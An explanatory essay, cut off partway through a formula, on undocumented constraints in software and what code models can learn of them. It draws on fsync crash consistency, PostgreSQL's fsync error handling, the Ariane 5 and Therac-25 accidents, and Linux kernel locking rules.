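# Undocumented constraints in software and what AI coding models can learn of them

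## What an undocumented constraint is and where it can be found

An undocumented or implicit constraint is a condition that software must meet to work but that its specification and documentation don't state. A specification here is any written statement of what a program must do, from an international standard to a two-line task description. For example, a routine may have to hold a lock before it touches certain data, or a program may have to keep an odd output format because a customer's script depends on it. Programmers learn such rules from colleagues and from failures. Code models, which are language models trained on source code and other text, learn mostly from what people have published, and they now write a large share of new software. How much they can know about undocumented constraints is partly an empirical question and partly one of simple probability.

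### One way of saving a file, several outcomes

Many programs save a document by creating a temporary file, writing the new version into it, closing it, and renaming it over the old file. Because of the rename, any other program that opens the file while the computer keeps running gets either the whole old version or the whole new one. POSIX, the standard that defines the calls programs make to Unix-like operating systems, requires rename to work this way.

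POSIX has no rule for what a rename leaves behind after a power cut. Bornholt, Kaufmann and colleagues (2016) worked through the possible outcomes in *Specifying and Checking File System Crash-Consistency Models*. The operating system keeps new data in memory and sends it to the disk later, in whatever order is fastest, so the rename can reach the disk before the data does. If the power fails in between, the file's name points to a new copy that is empty or incomplete, and the old version is gone. In 2009 this happened to many users of ext4, then a new Linux file system (the part of the operating system that organises files on the disk). They reported that nearly every file any application had written was empty afterwards. Adding one line before the program closes the file, a call to `fsync`, prevents this by making the program wait until the data is on the disk.

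Without that line, whether the same code can leave an incomplete file after a crash depends on the user's file system. Bornholt and colleagues ran the four steps on six file systems under Linux 4.1 and FreeBSD 10.2 and generated the disk states that a crash could leave. Only btrfs, another Linux file system, guaranteed a complete old or new version when replacing an existing file. On a first save under a new name, btrfs too can leave an incomplete file.

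The ext4 developers responded to the 2009 data losses with a workaround. According to *Wislist for Linux from the mold linker's POV* (Ts'o, 2024), a mailing-list message by ext4's maintainer, the file system detects a rename over an existing file and waits until the new data is on disk before recording the rename there. An administrator can turn this off with a mount option. The manual entry for the option describes the workaround as providing "roughly the same level of guarantees as ext3", the older file system, and many programmers concluded that they could leave out `fsync`. The developers of the GNOME desktop and of dpkg, Debian's package installer, removed the call on ext4 to gain speed, and some of their users lost data. But when Bornholt and colleagues tested ext4, the rename did not wait for the data, and a crash could still leave part of a file.

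In 2022 an engineer at Huawei reported that a save in the vim editor could end in a zero-length file even with the workaround on. Ts'o (2022), in *ext4*, replied that the workaround had only ever been a best effort. Ts'o put the dangerous interval at 30 seconds without the workaround and a few hundred milliseconds with it. The shorter interval later grew to as much as five seconds, plus the time for the write, when the kernel developers changed a different default setting. So an unchanged program on the same file system became more likely to lose data because of a decision its author had no reason to hear about. The accounts from 2016, 2022 and 2024 differ slightly on whether the rename waits, perhaps because kernel versions and settings differ, but not on the practical rule that a program that must not lose data should call `fsync` before the rename.

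### How common such dependence is

In *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014) looked for the same kind of dependence in eleven widely used systems, including the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the version-control systems Git and Mercurial, and VMware Player.

Their tool, ALICE, simulates crashes without cutting the power. It runs an application through a short workload, such as inserting one record, and logs every call that touches the file system. It then breaks each call into the smallest changes a disk could make separately, such as writing one block or adding one directory entry, and uses a model of the file system to work out which combinations of those changes a crash might leave behind. The default model allows almost any order and any partial result unless the program has called `fsync`. For each combination, ALICE rebuilds the files and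 runs the researchers' checker script, which runs the application's normal recovery and tests whether the data is still sound.

The team found 60 vulnerabilities, places in the source code that are correct only if the file system has a particular property. Ten of the eleven applications needed certain updates to be written to disk either completely or not at all, and seven had trouble recovering if writes reached the disk out of order. In 25 cases the application could no longer open its data, and in five it returned wrong results without reporting an error.

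Many of the 60 cannot occur on the file systems people use. When models of real file systems replaced the permissive default, 10 remained on ext3 in its safest mode, 17 on ext4 and 31 on btrfs. Btrfs had the most, even though it was the one that handled the rename correctly, because it reorders other operations aggressively. A programmer who had learned "btrfs is safe" from the file-saving case would go wrong in most of the others. The ext4 workaround for renames covers three of the 60.

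The total is better evidence of how often software relies on unstated conditions than of how often people lose data. Pillai and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about the disk, and where an application's documentation promised nothing, they judged it by what an ordinary user would expect. The developers of GDBM, Git and Mercurial had not set out to provide crash guarantees at all. Developers acted on five of the findings, three of which concerned a missing `fsync` on the parent directory, a step that the Linux documentation explicitly recommends. Pillai and colleagues suspected that developers acted because of the recommendation, since they often dismissed reports about the order of directory operations, which the team thought might be the greater danger.

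### When fsync itself fails

So far `fsync` has been the remedy. In March 2018 the developers of the PostgreSQL database learned that they had misunderstood it.

PostgreSQL hands changed data to the operating system and periodically runs a checkpoint, in which it calls `fsync` and, if that succeeds, moves forward the point from which it would replay its log after a crash. Ringer (2018), in *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss*, described a case in which the disk failed to store some of the data, `fsync` returned an error, and PostgreSQL rightly abandoned the checkpoint. When PostgreSQL tried again, the second `fsync` succeeded because the first had cleared the error mark, although the data had never reached the disk. PostgreSQL then completed the checkpoint and kept running with that data missing. According to Ringer, a successful `fsync` means that all writes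 since the last `fsync` are on disk, but PostgreSQL's developers had assumed it covered all writes since the last *successful* one.

Tom Lane, another PostgreSQL developer, replied first, "Surely you jest." He held that POSIX was entirely clear, and that a successful `fsync` covers all earlier writes, no matter when the program issued them. Ringer, reading the same page of the standard, found nothing about what happens after an error. Thomas Munro agreed with Lane's reading. Justin Pryzby tested Linux with a virtual disk set up to fail on purpose. The first `fsync` returned an error, and the second, after the program had closed and reopened the file, returned success. Kernel developers chose this design because such errors most often happen when someone pulls out a USB stick during a copy, and a kernel that kept all the unwritable data could run out of memory.

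This information was in public text for some time before the people who most needed it absorbed it. Munro found a comment by the kernel developer Jeff Layton saying that Linux had never kept such data for another attempt, and Ringer had already described the problem on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

According to *Fsync Errors*, a page on the PostgreSQL wiki, PostgreSQL now stops with a fatal error when `fsync` fails, and its developers also made the change in five older versions. The developers of MySQL and MongoDB made similar changes. The page also lists what a retry does on each operating system. FreeBSD keeps the data and tries again, while NetBSD and macOS discard it. The entry for Windows, AIX and HP-UX is "unknown". The PostgreSQL manual has since gained a warning that, on some systems, the state of the data in memory after a failed write is unknown. Belousov (2019)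 reproduces this warning in *fsync and latest PostgreSQL*.

After the problem became known, Rebello, Patel and colleagues studied how PostgreSQL and four other data stores react to a failed `fsync` on three Linux file systems. In *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, they report that the data stores used many strategies but none was sufficient, and a failed `fsync` could still have catastrophic results. Edge (2019), in *Better guidance for database developers*, reports that Richard Hipp, the creator of SQLite, and Andres Freund of PostgreSQL both complained at a Linux conference that there was no definitive documentation of interfaces such as `fsync`.

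### Domain knowledge, specification, requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson supplied a useful vocabulary for such cases in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave's own later account of the paper puts the emphasis on the environment, which for requirements "is the only thing". University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course notes, takes its definitions from the paper. A requirement, R, is a property the customer wants the world to have. Domain knowledge, K, is what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the program. A specification, S, is a property that programmers can implement directly and that helps to bring R about. The three must stand in this relation:

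K, S ⊢ R

K and S together entail R, meaning that if the domain knowledge is true and the program does what the specification requires, the requirement must be met. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches this as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) sets a demanding standard for S, which is that it should let the implementer build the machine without any further knowledge of the environment.

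For the file save, R is that after a power cut the file holds either the complete old version or the complete new one, and S is the four steps. K and S do not entail R, because K, as far as POSIX supplies it, does not specify the order in which the rename and the data reach the disk. An implicit constraint is a condition *c*, absent from the written K and S, such that K and S alone do not entail R, but K, S and *c* do. Two conditions could serve as *c* here, one added to S ("call `fsync` before closing") and the other to K ("this program runs only on btrfs and only replaces existing files"). Software can also work for years with *c* in neither, as long as *c* happens to be true wherever the software runs.

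Adding to S is not enough. The version with `fsync` entails R only if a successful `fsync` means that the data is on the disk, which is another item of K. According to Freund's message *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)*, PostgreSQL's developers had assumed that the operating system would report any error at the next `fsync` and keep reporting it until someone resolved it. On Linux and several other systems, this assumption was false. A programmer told only to "call `fsync`, and retry if it fails" would have needed to know more about the environment, which Jackson's standard is meant to make unnecessary. It seems doubtful that any specification of a program that stores data meets the standard completely, so it is more useful to ask which items of K somebody has checked.

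### Knowledge that stays with people

Some of the missing K and S is tacit knowledge, which is what experienced people know and act on without having written it down. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's standard example is that people can pick out a face they know from a thousand others but usually cannot say how.

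In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur drew on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to make the related claim that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the source text and documentation are by-products. In one of his cases, the group that wrote a compiler gave it to a second group that wanted to extend it, along with the full source text, ample documentation and personal advice. The second group repeatedly produced designs that ignored the compiler's existing facilities and patched around them. Members of the first group saw the problems at once and could propose simple changes that fitted the existing structure.

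The two accounts differ on whether people can explain what they know when asked. In Polanyi's account they cannot, and a learner has to acquire the knowledge by practising alongside them. In Naur's, programmers can explain why each part of the program is as it is and can judge a proposed change, and this ability is his test for having the theory. But they cannot write down in advance the answers to every question a future change might raise. If Naur is right, asking works for as long as the people are there to ask. The rule about failed `fsync` calls was even easier to explain. Layton stated it in a sentence once Ringer raised the matter, and it had gone unwritten mainly because nobody had thought it needed writing down.

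### The four places

A constraint that the documentation lacks may still be discoverable, and the way to discover it depends on where it sits.

An undocumented constraint may sit **elsewhere in the code**, where reading all of the code reveals it. PostgreSQL already stopped with a fatal error when `fsync` failed on its log files, but it retried when `fsync` failed on its main data files. A reader who compared the two would have seen the same error handled differently and had a reason to ask why. Inferring rules from how most callers behave applies the same idea systematically.

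Other constraints appear only in **the running program's behaviour**. Pillai and colleagues found it hard to tell from source code how an application updates its files, because the logic runs through several layers and many files, whereas a trace of one run showed the updates in order. Some of the faults they found can be triggered by killing the program partway through, without a power cut. These faults had mostly minor consequences, which the team thought might be because they are easy to test for. If an older program's behaviour counts as correct, comparison with it can reveal further rules.

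The third place is **the environment**, meaning everything a program runs with but does not contain: hardware, operating system, data, other services and users. It includes the ext4 mount option and the kernel default that changed the vim user's odds. A test on a developer's laptop with btrfs does not show how the program will behave on a customer's server with ext4, and a test on a healthy disk does not show how it will behave on a failing one. Somebody needs access to the real environment or, like Pryzby, has to build a stand-in that fails in the same way.

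Last, a constraint may be **known only to the developers**, so someone has to ask them. Pillai and colleagues learned only by talking to SQLite's developers that its default mode does not guarantee that a completed transaction survives a crash; the documentation had led them to think it did. For Git, they found no documented guarantee, and gathered from mailing-list discussions that its developers expected the file system to keep every operation in order.

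A constraint can be in more than one of these places, and the places can change over time. The `fsync` rule was always a fact of the environment. A few kernel developers knew it, an accident exposed it to others, and it ended up in a manual. It then stopped being implicit for PostgreSQL's users, but it is still mostly implicit for developers of other programs who haven't read that manual.

### How code models learn

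Developers first train the model on a public code corpus, which is openly available source code and its surrounding text, to predict each next fragment from everything before it. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, points out that the training data at this stage is a stream of valid programs with no explicit negative examples. A save routine with `fsync` and one without both count as valid code. Which one the model tends to write depends on how often each appears and whether the surrounding text explains the difference.

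In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts programming tasks, the developers' system runs tests on the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Zhao objects that this signal is a single bit, pass or fail, with no indication of where or why. A more basic problem for implicit constraints is that the signal covers only what the tests exercise. An ordinary test suite does not cut the power, so both save routines get the same reward. If the reward also counts speed, the unsafe one gets more. In an experiment by Pillai and colleagues on ext3, one `fsync` took about four seconds because 250 MB of unrelated data had to be written to disk first.

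In use, the model often works as a coding agent, which can read files, run commands and tests, and revise its work. At this stage it can learn facts that no corpus contained, such as how the disk on a particular machine is mounted.

Public corpora contain much more than code. The Stack v2, an open training set from 2024, includes issue discussions, pull requests and documentation. The exchanges about ext4 and `fsync` are all on the open web, and the one from 2022 includes a proposed patch and Ts'o's reasons for thinking it would not help much. Such records of failed attempts usually disappear, and open-source projects that argue by mailing list are unusual in keeping them. Most companies keep their source code and incident reports private, chip makers often release detailed manuals only under confidentiality agreements, and an approach that a programmer tries and soon abandons leaves no record.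 The leading AI companies do not publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders can infer these gaps only from what is publicly accessible, and a company may have bought or licensed material that fills some of them.

Text in the corpus can also mislead. The public record contains both Lane's and Ringer's readings of POSIX, and both the reassuring ext4 manual text and the experiment that contradicts it. This text also goes out of date. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-generated code, observes that programmers have always relied on a short README, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions about other people's libraries, and that an update can break those assumptions within hours. The essay adds that code models introduce a second layer of guessing, about what the human wants.

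### A limit on what text can tell

Suppose a model sees a text *x*, made up of the task and whatever files are in front of it, and must choose an action *a*. Which action is right depends on a fact *e* that *x* does not contain. Let *q*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the model chooses *a*. Because *e* can influence the choice only through *x*, the model's chance of being right on a given text is the sum over all actions of *q*(*a* | *x*) · P(*a* is right | *x*). That is a weighted average, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Averaging over all the texts the model meets gives the ceiling:

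accuracy ≤ Σₓ P(*x*) · maxₐ P(*a* is right | *x*)

Suppose a maintenance task reads the same at every site that runs a program, but 70% of the sites need action A and 30% need action B. A model of any size that sees only the text can be right at most 70% of the time, and it reaches 70% only by always answering A. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time does worse, at 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Always answering A is the most accurate strategy, but it gets every B site wrong.

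Running one command that shows which kind of site this is, or asking somebody who knows, raises the highest possible accuracy to 100%. Following a less reliable probe that is correct with probability *p* gives an accuracy of *p*, so this helps only if *p* is above 0.7. Below that, A is the better choice even when the probe indicates B.

The ceiling applies to a fixed *x*, and an agent with tools can enlarge *x*. It also applies to human experts with the same text in front of them. It holds only if *x* carries no information about *e*, which is often false. A version number, a strange comment or a leftover configuration file may move the odds from 70–30 to 99–1, and a model that has seen millions of repositories may be better than most people at noticing such clues. The percentages in the example are invented. For real constraints, the numbers have to come from cases and measurements, and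 there is no reason to expect them to be similar across domains.

Sometimes one action is right under every value of *e*, so the right choice doesn't depend on *e*. In the file save example, calling `fsync` before the rename is correct on ext4, btrfs and the other file systems in the test, so a model that always does this doesn't need to identify the file system. But the call takes time, and the developers of GNOME and dpkg, who knew what `fsync` was for, decided against it for that reason. Knowledge of *e* matters most where no such cautious option exists or where people find its drawbacks too great.

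We can check this argument against Zhao's paper, which also attributes the limits of learning mainly to the information a task provides and only secondarily to model size. Zhao sorts tasks into five levels by the quality of feedback. At Level 0, different hypotheses produce identical observations, so no amount of data helps. At Level 4, a machine can verify each output immediately, as a compiler or proof checker does. Zhao classes code generation as a Level 3 problem, in which wrong guesses eventually come to light but right ones are never confirmed, and attributes its steady progress to the Level 4 checks that supplement this feedback.

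The two arguments are compatible, but Zhao's Level 0 is stricter than the ceiling derived above because it requires that no interaction of any kind could distinguish the hypotheses. The 70–30 task looks like Level 0 to a model that can only read, but it stops being Level 0 once the model can run a command. Zhao stresses this advantage of code, that a learner can execute a program and observe the result, whereas most machine learning relies on passive data. Crash behaviour fits Level 3 rather well, since Pillai and colleagues could show with one bad disk image that a file system lacks a property, but no number of good images could show that the file system has it.

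Zhao's optimism about code is conditional, though. Zhao argues that patterns learned in one program carry over to another because a component's meaning depends mainly on its parts, and gives the example of a sorting function, which behaves the same everywhere "provided it has no side effects or shared state". Saving a file is a side effect, and the disk is shared state. Zhao also proposes determining a task's level in advance from its specification alone, by asking, among other things, whether any interaction could separate the competing hypotheses. But the specification omits an implicit constraint, so the assessor has no cue that there are competing hypotheses to separate. Writing a save routine would look to the assessor like a task with excellent feedback, because the code compiles and passes its tests even without `fsync`.

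## Ariane 5 and Therac-25: reused code in conditions it was not written for

In the `fsync` cases, programs stayed the same while the systems under them changed. Engineers create a similar mismatch when they move working code into a new product. Two accidents of this kind are unusually well documented: the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and six massive radiation overdoses from the Therac-25, a medical accelerator, between 1985 and 1987.

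### The loss of flight 501

Ariane 5 was the planned successor to Ariane 4, the European launcher then in service. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that tried to convert a number to a format too small to hold it.

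The rocket had two inertial reference systems, units that measure attitude and movement with laser gyroscopes and accelerometers. Each had its own computer and sent its results to the main on-board computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active and the other ran alongside as a backup. They had identical hardware and ran the same software, nearly all of it from Ariane 4.

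About 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, the backup unit's computer shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The nozzles swung to their limits, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

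Both units had failed while converting a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit. This raised an exception, an error signal that a program can handle, but the code had no protection for this conversion. The system specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing its details and stopping the processor. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, this rule came from a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to the other unit makes sense when one breaks at random, but it doesn't help with a software design error that both units share.

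The conversion belonged to a function that had no use in flight. It aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north, assuming the rocket was standing still. On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and the function kept running for 50 seconds after that. If controllers halted the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. Flight mode on Ariane 5 began three seconds before the ignition command, so the function was due to stop about ten seconds after it caused both units to fail.

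### Seven variables, four of them protected

The developers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because protecting every conversion would have taken processing time and they had set a target of 80% for the maximum load on the unit's processor. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision.

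The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in the analysis. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The board found no direct reference in the source code to why three variables were left unprotected. The project's documents gave the reasoning, but there were so many of them that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

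An engineer or a code model with only the code to read could still have worked out that the conversion fails for any value above 32,767. They could also have seen that it lacks the protection that comparable conversions in the same part of the code have, an inconsistency much like PostgreSQL's two ways of handling a failed `fsync`, and that the alignment function keeps running after lift-off. These findings are enough to justify a question to the developers.

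Reading the code could not have shown whether the horizontal bias could exceed 32,767 in flight, because that depends on the trajectory, which was in neither the code nor the unit's specification. With the same code, the value could exceed that limit on Ariane 5 but not on Ariane 4. A reader also could not have known whether the missing protection was a decision or an oversight. The 80% workload target explains the omission, but the board reports the target only as something it had been told.

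A cautious reader might have protected the variable anyway, for example by capping it at 32,767. That would probably have been harmless on both rockets, since the result had no use after lift-off, but it would have used processor time, which had a limit the reader didn't know about. Ending the alignment as soon as flight mode starts would have removed the restart feature that Ariane 4 had needed in 1989. The board's first recommendation was to switch the function off immediately after lift-off, which removes the danger but keeps the feature. A reader would need to know what the 50 seconds were for to choose that solution with any confidence.

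### Would a written precondition have saved the rocket?

Bertrand Meyer, the creator of the programming language Eiffel, advocates Design by Contract, in which each routine explicitly states what it requires of its input (its precondition) and what it delivers. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the loss of flight 501 a "reuse specification error" and proposed that the conversion routine should have begun with the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They wrote that this would "probably" have prevented the crash.

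Jézéquel and Meyer gave three ways in which a precondition could have helped catch the error. Testers can have preconditions checked automatically while the program runs, which might have revealed it. The checks can also stay on in flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer thought the limit on processor load would probably have ruled that out. They put most weight on documentation. They argued that a quality-assurance team would have checked every call to the routine against the precondition and seen at once that Ariane 5 did not satisfy it.

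The inquiry board agreed that the variable could not reach the limit on an Ariane 4 flight, but it also found that the designers had not analysed or fully understood which values the variable might take after lift-off. This casts doubt on the view that the original analysis was right for Ariane 4 and became wrong only with the new trajectory. The old code may have been safe for reasons that nobody had properly worked out, in which case there was no complete justification to write down.

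In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997), who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, doubted that the team would have written the precondition at all, because it considered an overflow improbable. The team might also have written the precondition wrongly. Jézéquel and Meyer's own version takes an integer as input, so the conversion from floating point would have failed before the check. It also has no lower bound, so it would have accepted a negative number too large for 16 bits. If the routine rescales the value as it converts it, the correct maximum isn't 32,767 either. These slips are easy to repair, and a two-page magazine article shouldn't be held to the standard of flight code, but the person who has to write a check is often the one who overlooked the danger.

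Garlington's objection about information is harder to answer. A reviewer needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to see that the precondition was false, and it had been deliberately left out of the supplier's specification. A reviewer from the main contractor could have obtained it, but the contractor had helped decide to leave it out and might well have seen no reason to reconsider.

Checks during testing would have had a similar problem, since a check reports an error only if a test produces the bad value. The supplier tested the unit thoroughly for environmental conditions such as those of flight, but never with the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The project simulated complete flights, but with software models in place of the two real units. It had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified already and partly because the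 test electronics could not reproduce their precision. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong, because a system test should show whether the parts work together, even if this makes the test somewhat less accurate.

Garlington argued that a realistic test would have made the precondition unnecessary, because the code would have failed in the laboratory exactly as it did in flight. The board's evidence supports this. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual trajectory, and the simulation reproduced the failure.

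The exchange continued online. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language the Ariane code was written in, agreed that interfaces should state their requirements but found the claim about Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". Jézéquel's reply made a more modest and better claim than "probably yes". He said that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context.

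Garlington is right about the claim as first printed. Finding the mismatch on paper requires comparing the largest value the code accepts with the largest value the flight produces. A precondition supplies the first number, but the partners had removed the source of the second. Still, Garlington gives written limits too little credit. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board held that the unit's specification should have stated the restrictions its implementation imposed, and that stating them would have helped expose the conflict with the trajectory. A written limit also gives reviewers a specific question to ask, including about unusual trajectories that nobody has simulated. Wes Groleau, another engineer in the online discussion, suggested replacing "probably would have" with "might have", which fits the evidence.

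The Ariane 5 inquiry board recommended complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, trajectory data in the specifications, and a review to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software. It also recommended giving the documents that justify design decisions the same attention as code. Today's safety standards address this concern with rules for recording assumptions when code is reused.

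### The Therac-25 and its predecessors

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed its history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Their account has gaps because no official body ever investigated the accidents and only partial information about the software's development is available, as Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices*.

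AECL and a French company, CGR, had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to accelerators that already worked without one. Those accelerators had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when the machine is in an unsafe state. The computer only added convenience. AECL then designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Leveson and Turner report that the company decided not to duplicate all the existing interlocks and left more of the protection to software. One programmer developed that software from the Therac-6 program and also reused routines from the Therac-20.

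The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, it needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a metal target and a filter absorbed most of the beam. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. Running the beam at the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position would therefore be extremely dangerous.

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electrons and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. One part of the program positioned the turntable according to the corrected entry. Another had already loaded the beam settings for X-rays and was setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but it cleared a flag too early and so detected only those made in the first of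 several short delays. The operator finished within the eight seconds, so the turntable was set for electrons and the beam for X-rays. The program appears to have had no check that the two settings matched.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator, used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed. Based on later simulations, the patient was estimated to have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same key sequence led to a second overdose, and that patient died within a month.

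The clinic had treated more than 500 people with the machine over two years before this happened. The program worked as long as nobody corrected the mode very quickly, but no manual mentioned this condition, and operators became faster with practice. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first accident and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. AECL also reproduced it once Hager explained that the editing had to be fast.

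### The same fault behind an interlock

After the news, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated the centre's Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using it, fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. Borger found that the blown fuses coincided with certain unusual editing sequences and that the same programming error was responsible. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

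The older software had depended on the hardware to block the beam whenever the beam settings and the turntable disagreed. In the notation of the previous section, that condition was part of K, the facts about the environment, for the Therac-20. AECL removed it from K for the Therac-25 but kept the routines that relied on it. Nothing suggests that anyone at AECL knew the interlocks had been catching this fault, and its quality-assurance manager was apparently unaware that the new machine contained Therac-20 routines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification for the figure.

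The Ariane developers had identified the dangerous variable, discussed it and recorded a decision, which later reviewers could in principle have found. Those reviewers would have needed to compare it with the new trajectory, which other engineers on the project had. For the Therac-25, by contrast, there was probably no document to find and nobody to ask. The only sign that the software depended on the interlocks was that another machine blew fuses, which looked like an electrical problem.

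The two faults also differ in how easily testing could find them. Any simulation of the Ariane 5 trajectory with the real software would have exposed the overflow, even if the tester did not suspect it. To expose the Therac-25 fault, a tester also had to make a particular correction within eight seconds. AECL's quality-assurance manager told users that the software had had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Ordinary use is a poor way to find a fault that depends on timing, and during any use on a machine with interlocks, the interlocks would have hidden the fault's consequences.

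A written contract looks more useful for the Therac-25 than for Ariane 5. "The turntable position matches the beam settings" is an invariant, a condition that must hold every time the program turns on the beam. A programmer could have written it down without knowing about fast typists or the Therac-20, and the machine had switches that reported the turntable's position.

But a software check can also be faulty, as an overdose in Yakima, Washington, showed in January 1987. The program skipped its check of the turntable position whenever a one-byte variable was zero. During setup, it added one to that variable on each of several hundred passes. A byte holds at most 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Unlike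 on Ariane, the code contained everything needed to find the overflow: the size of the variable, the repeated addition and the meaning of zero.

AECL corrected both errors and, under pressure from regulators and users, added hardware that monitored the turntable independently and shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner report that an outside consultant also inspected the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. The consultant found no improper execution paths but could not offer high confidence in the code because it was so complex and time was so short. AECL also fitted interlocks independent of the computer for those two functions.

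## The Linux kernel: locking rules that developers know and the documentation omits

The Therac-25's editing fault appeared only when an operator corrected an entry within eight seconds. In an operating-system kernel, the program that manages the hardware for all other programs, a similar fault may appear only when two processors access the same data within a few billionths of a second of each other. Kernel developers use locks to prevent this. The Linux kernel has thousands of locks, and for much of its data no document states which one a programmer must take. But its source code, past fixes and most of its developers' arguments are public, so a code model has about as good a chance of learning unwritten rules here as anywhere.

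### What a lock does

A lock is a marker in memory that only one thread can hold at a time. A thread takes the lock before it touches shared data and releases it afterwards, and any other thread that tries to take it in the meantime has to wait. C, the kernel's main language, doesn't link a lock to the data it protects, so programmers have to remember to take the right one. Code that skips the lock still compiles and usually works.

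The kernel keeps a record called an inode for every file in use. One of its fields, `i_flags`, holds on/off settings, such as whether the file is protected against changes. To switch one setting on, a processor reads the whole field, changes one bit and writes the field back. If two processors do this at the same moment, both read the old value. The first writes it back with write protection on. The second then writes back the old value with some other setting on, which switches write protection off again. The file is left unprotected, and no error appears. If either processor had run slightly later, both settings would have survived, so a test will almost always pass.

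The rule that prevents this is to hold a lock called `i_mutex` while changing the field. *LockDoc* (Lochmann, Schirmeier and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a comment in which a kernel developer stated the rule and added that at least one part of the kernel did not follow it. The developer therefore used, "out of an abundance of caution", a write that succeeds only if the field still holds the value that the processor read, and otherwise tries again. This keeps the function from erasing other threads' changes, but code that ignores the rule can still overwrite what the function wrote. The developer ends the comment by hoping that somebody will choose a lock with less overhead, document it and make all the code use it.

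Locking has no cautious option that is always right, as calling `fsync` every time was for saving files. Taking every lock that might matter slows the kernel down and can cause a deadlock, in which two threads each hold a lock that the other is waiting for. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how kernel bugs get fixed, describes such a case in io_uring, an interface for reading and writing data. Two pieces of code were each fine alone, but the normal code took lock A and then lock B, while the code that reported io_uring's status took B and then A.

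Linux has a built-in checker for this second kind of mistake. According to the kernel documentation's *Runtime locking correctness validator*, it tracks the order in which running code takes locks and detects any combination that could form a circle, however many locks are involved. It has no list of which data each lock protects, so it would not have caught the problem with `i_flags`.

### Learning the rule from the callers

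If most of the code follows a rule, the rule can be inferred from the code. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues used this idea to search Linux and OpenBSD for errors without knowing the systems' rules in advance.

One automated checking method looks for contradictions in code. A Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing, and if so used that pointer to print an error message. Either the check was unnecessary or printing the message would crash the kernel, and the checker could report the contradiction without determining which was true.

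For locks they proposed a statistical method. The checker provisionally assumes that every lock protects every variable. For each pair, it counts the places that use the variable (*n*) and those among them that hold the lock (*e*), and then calculates

z = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*), with *p*₀ = 0.9

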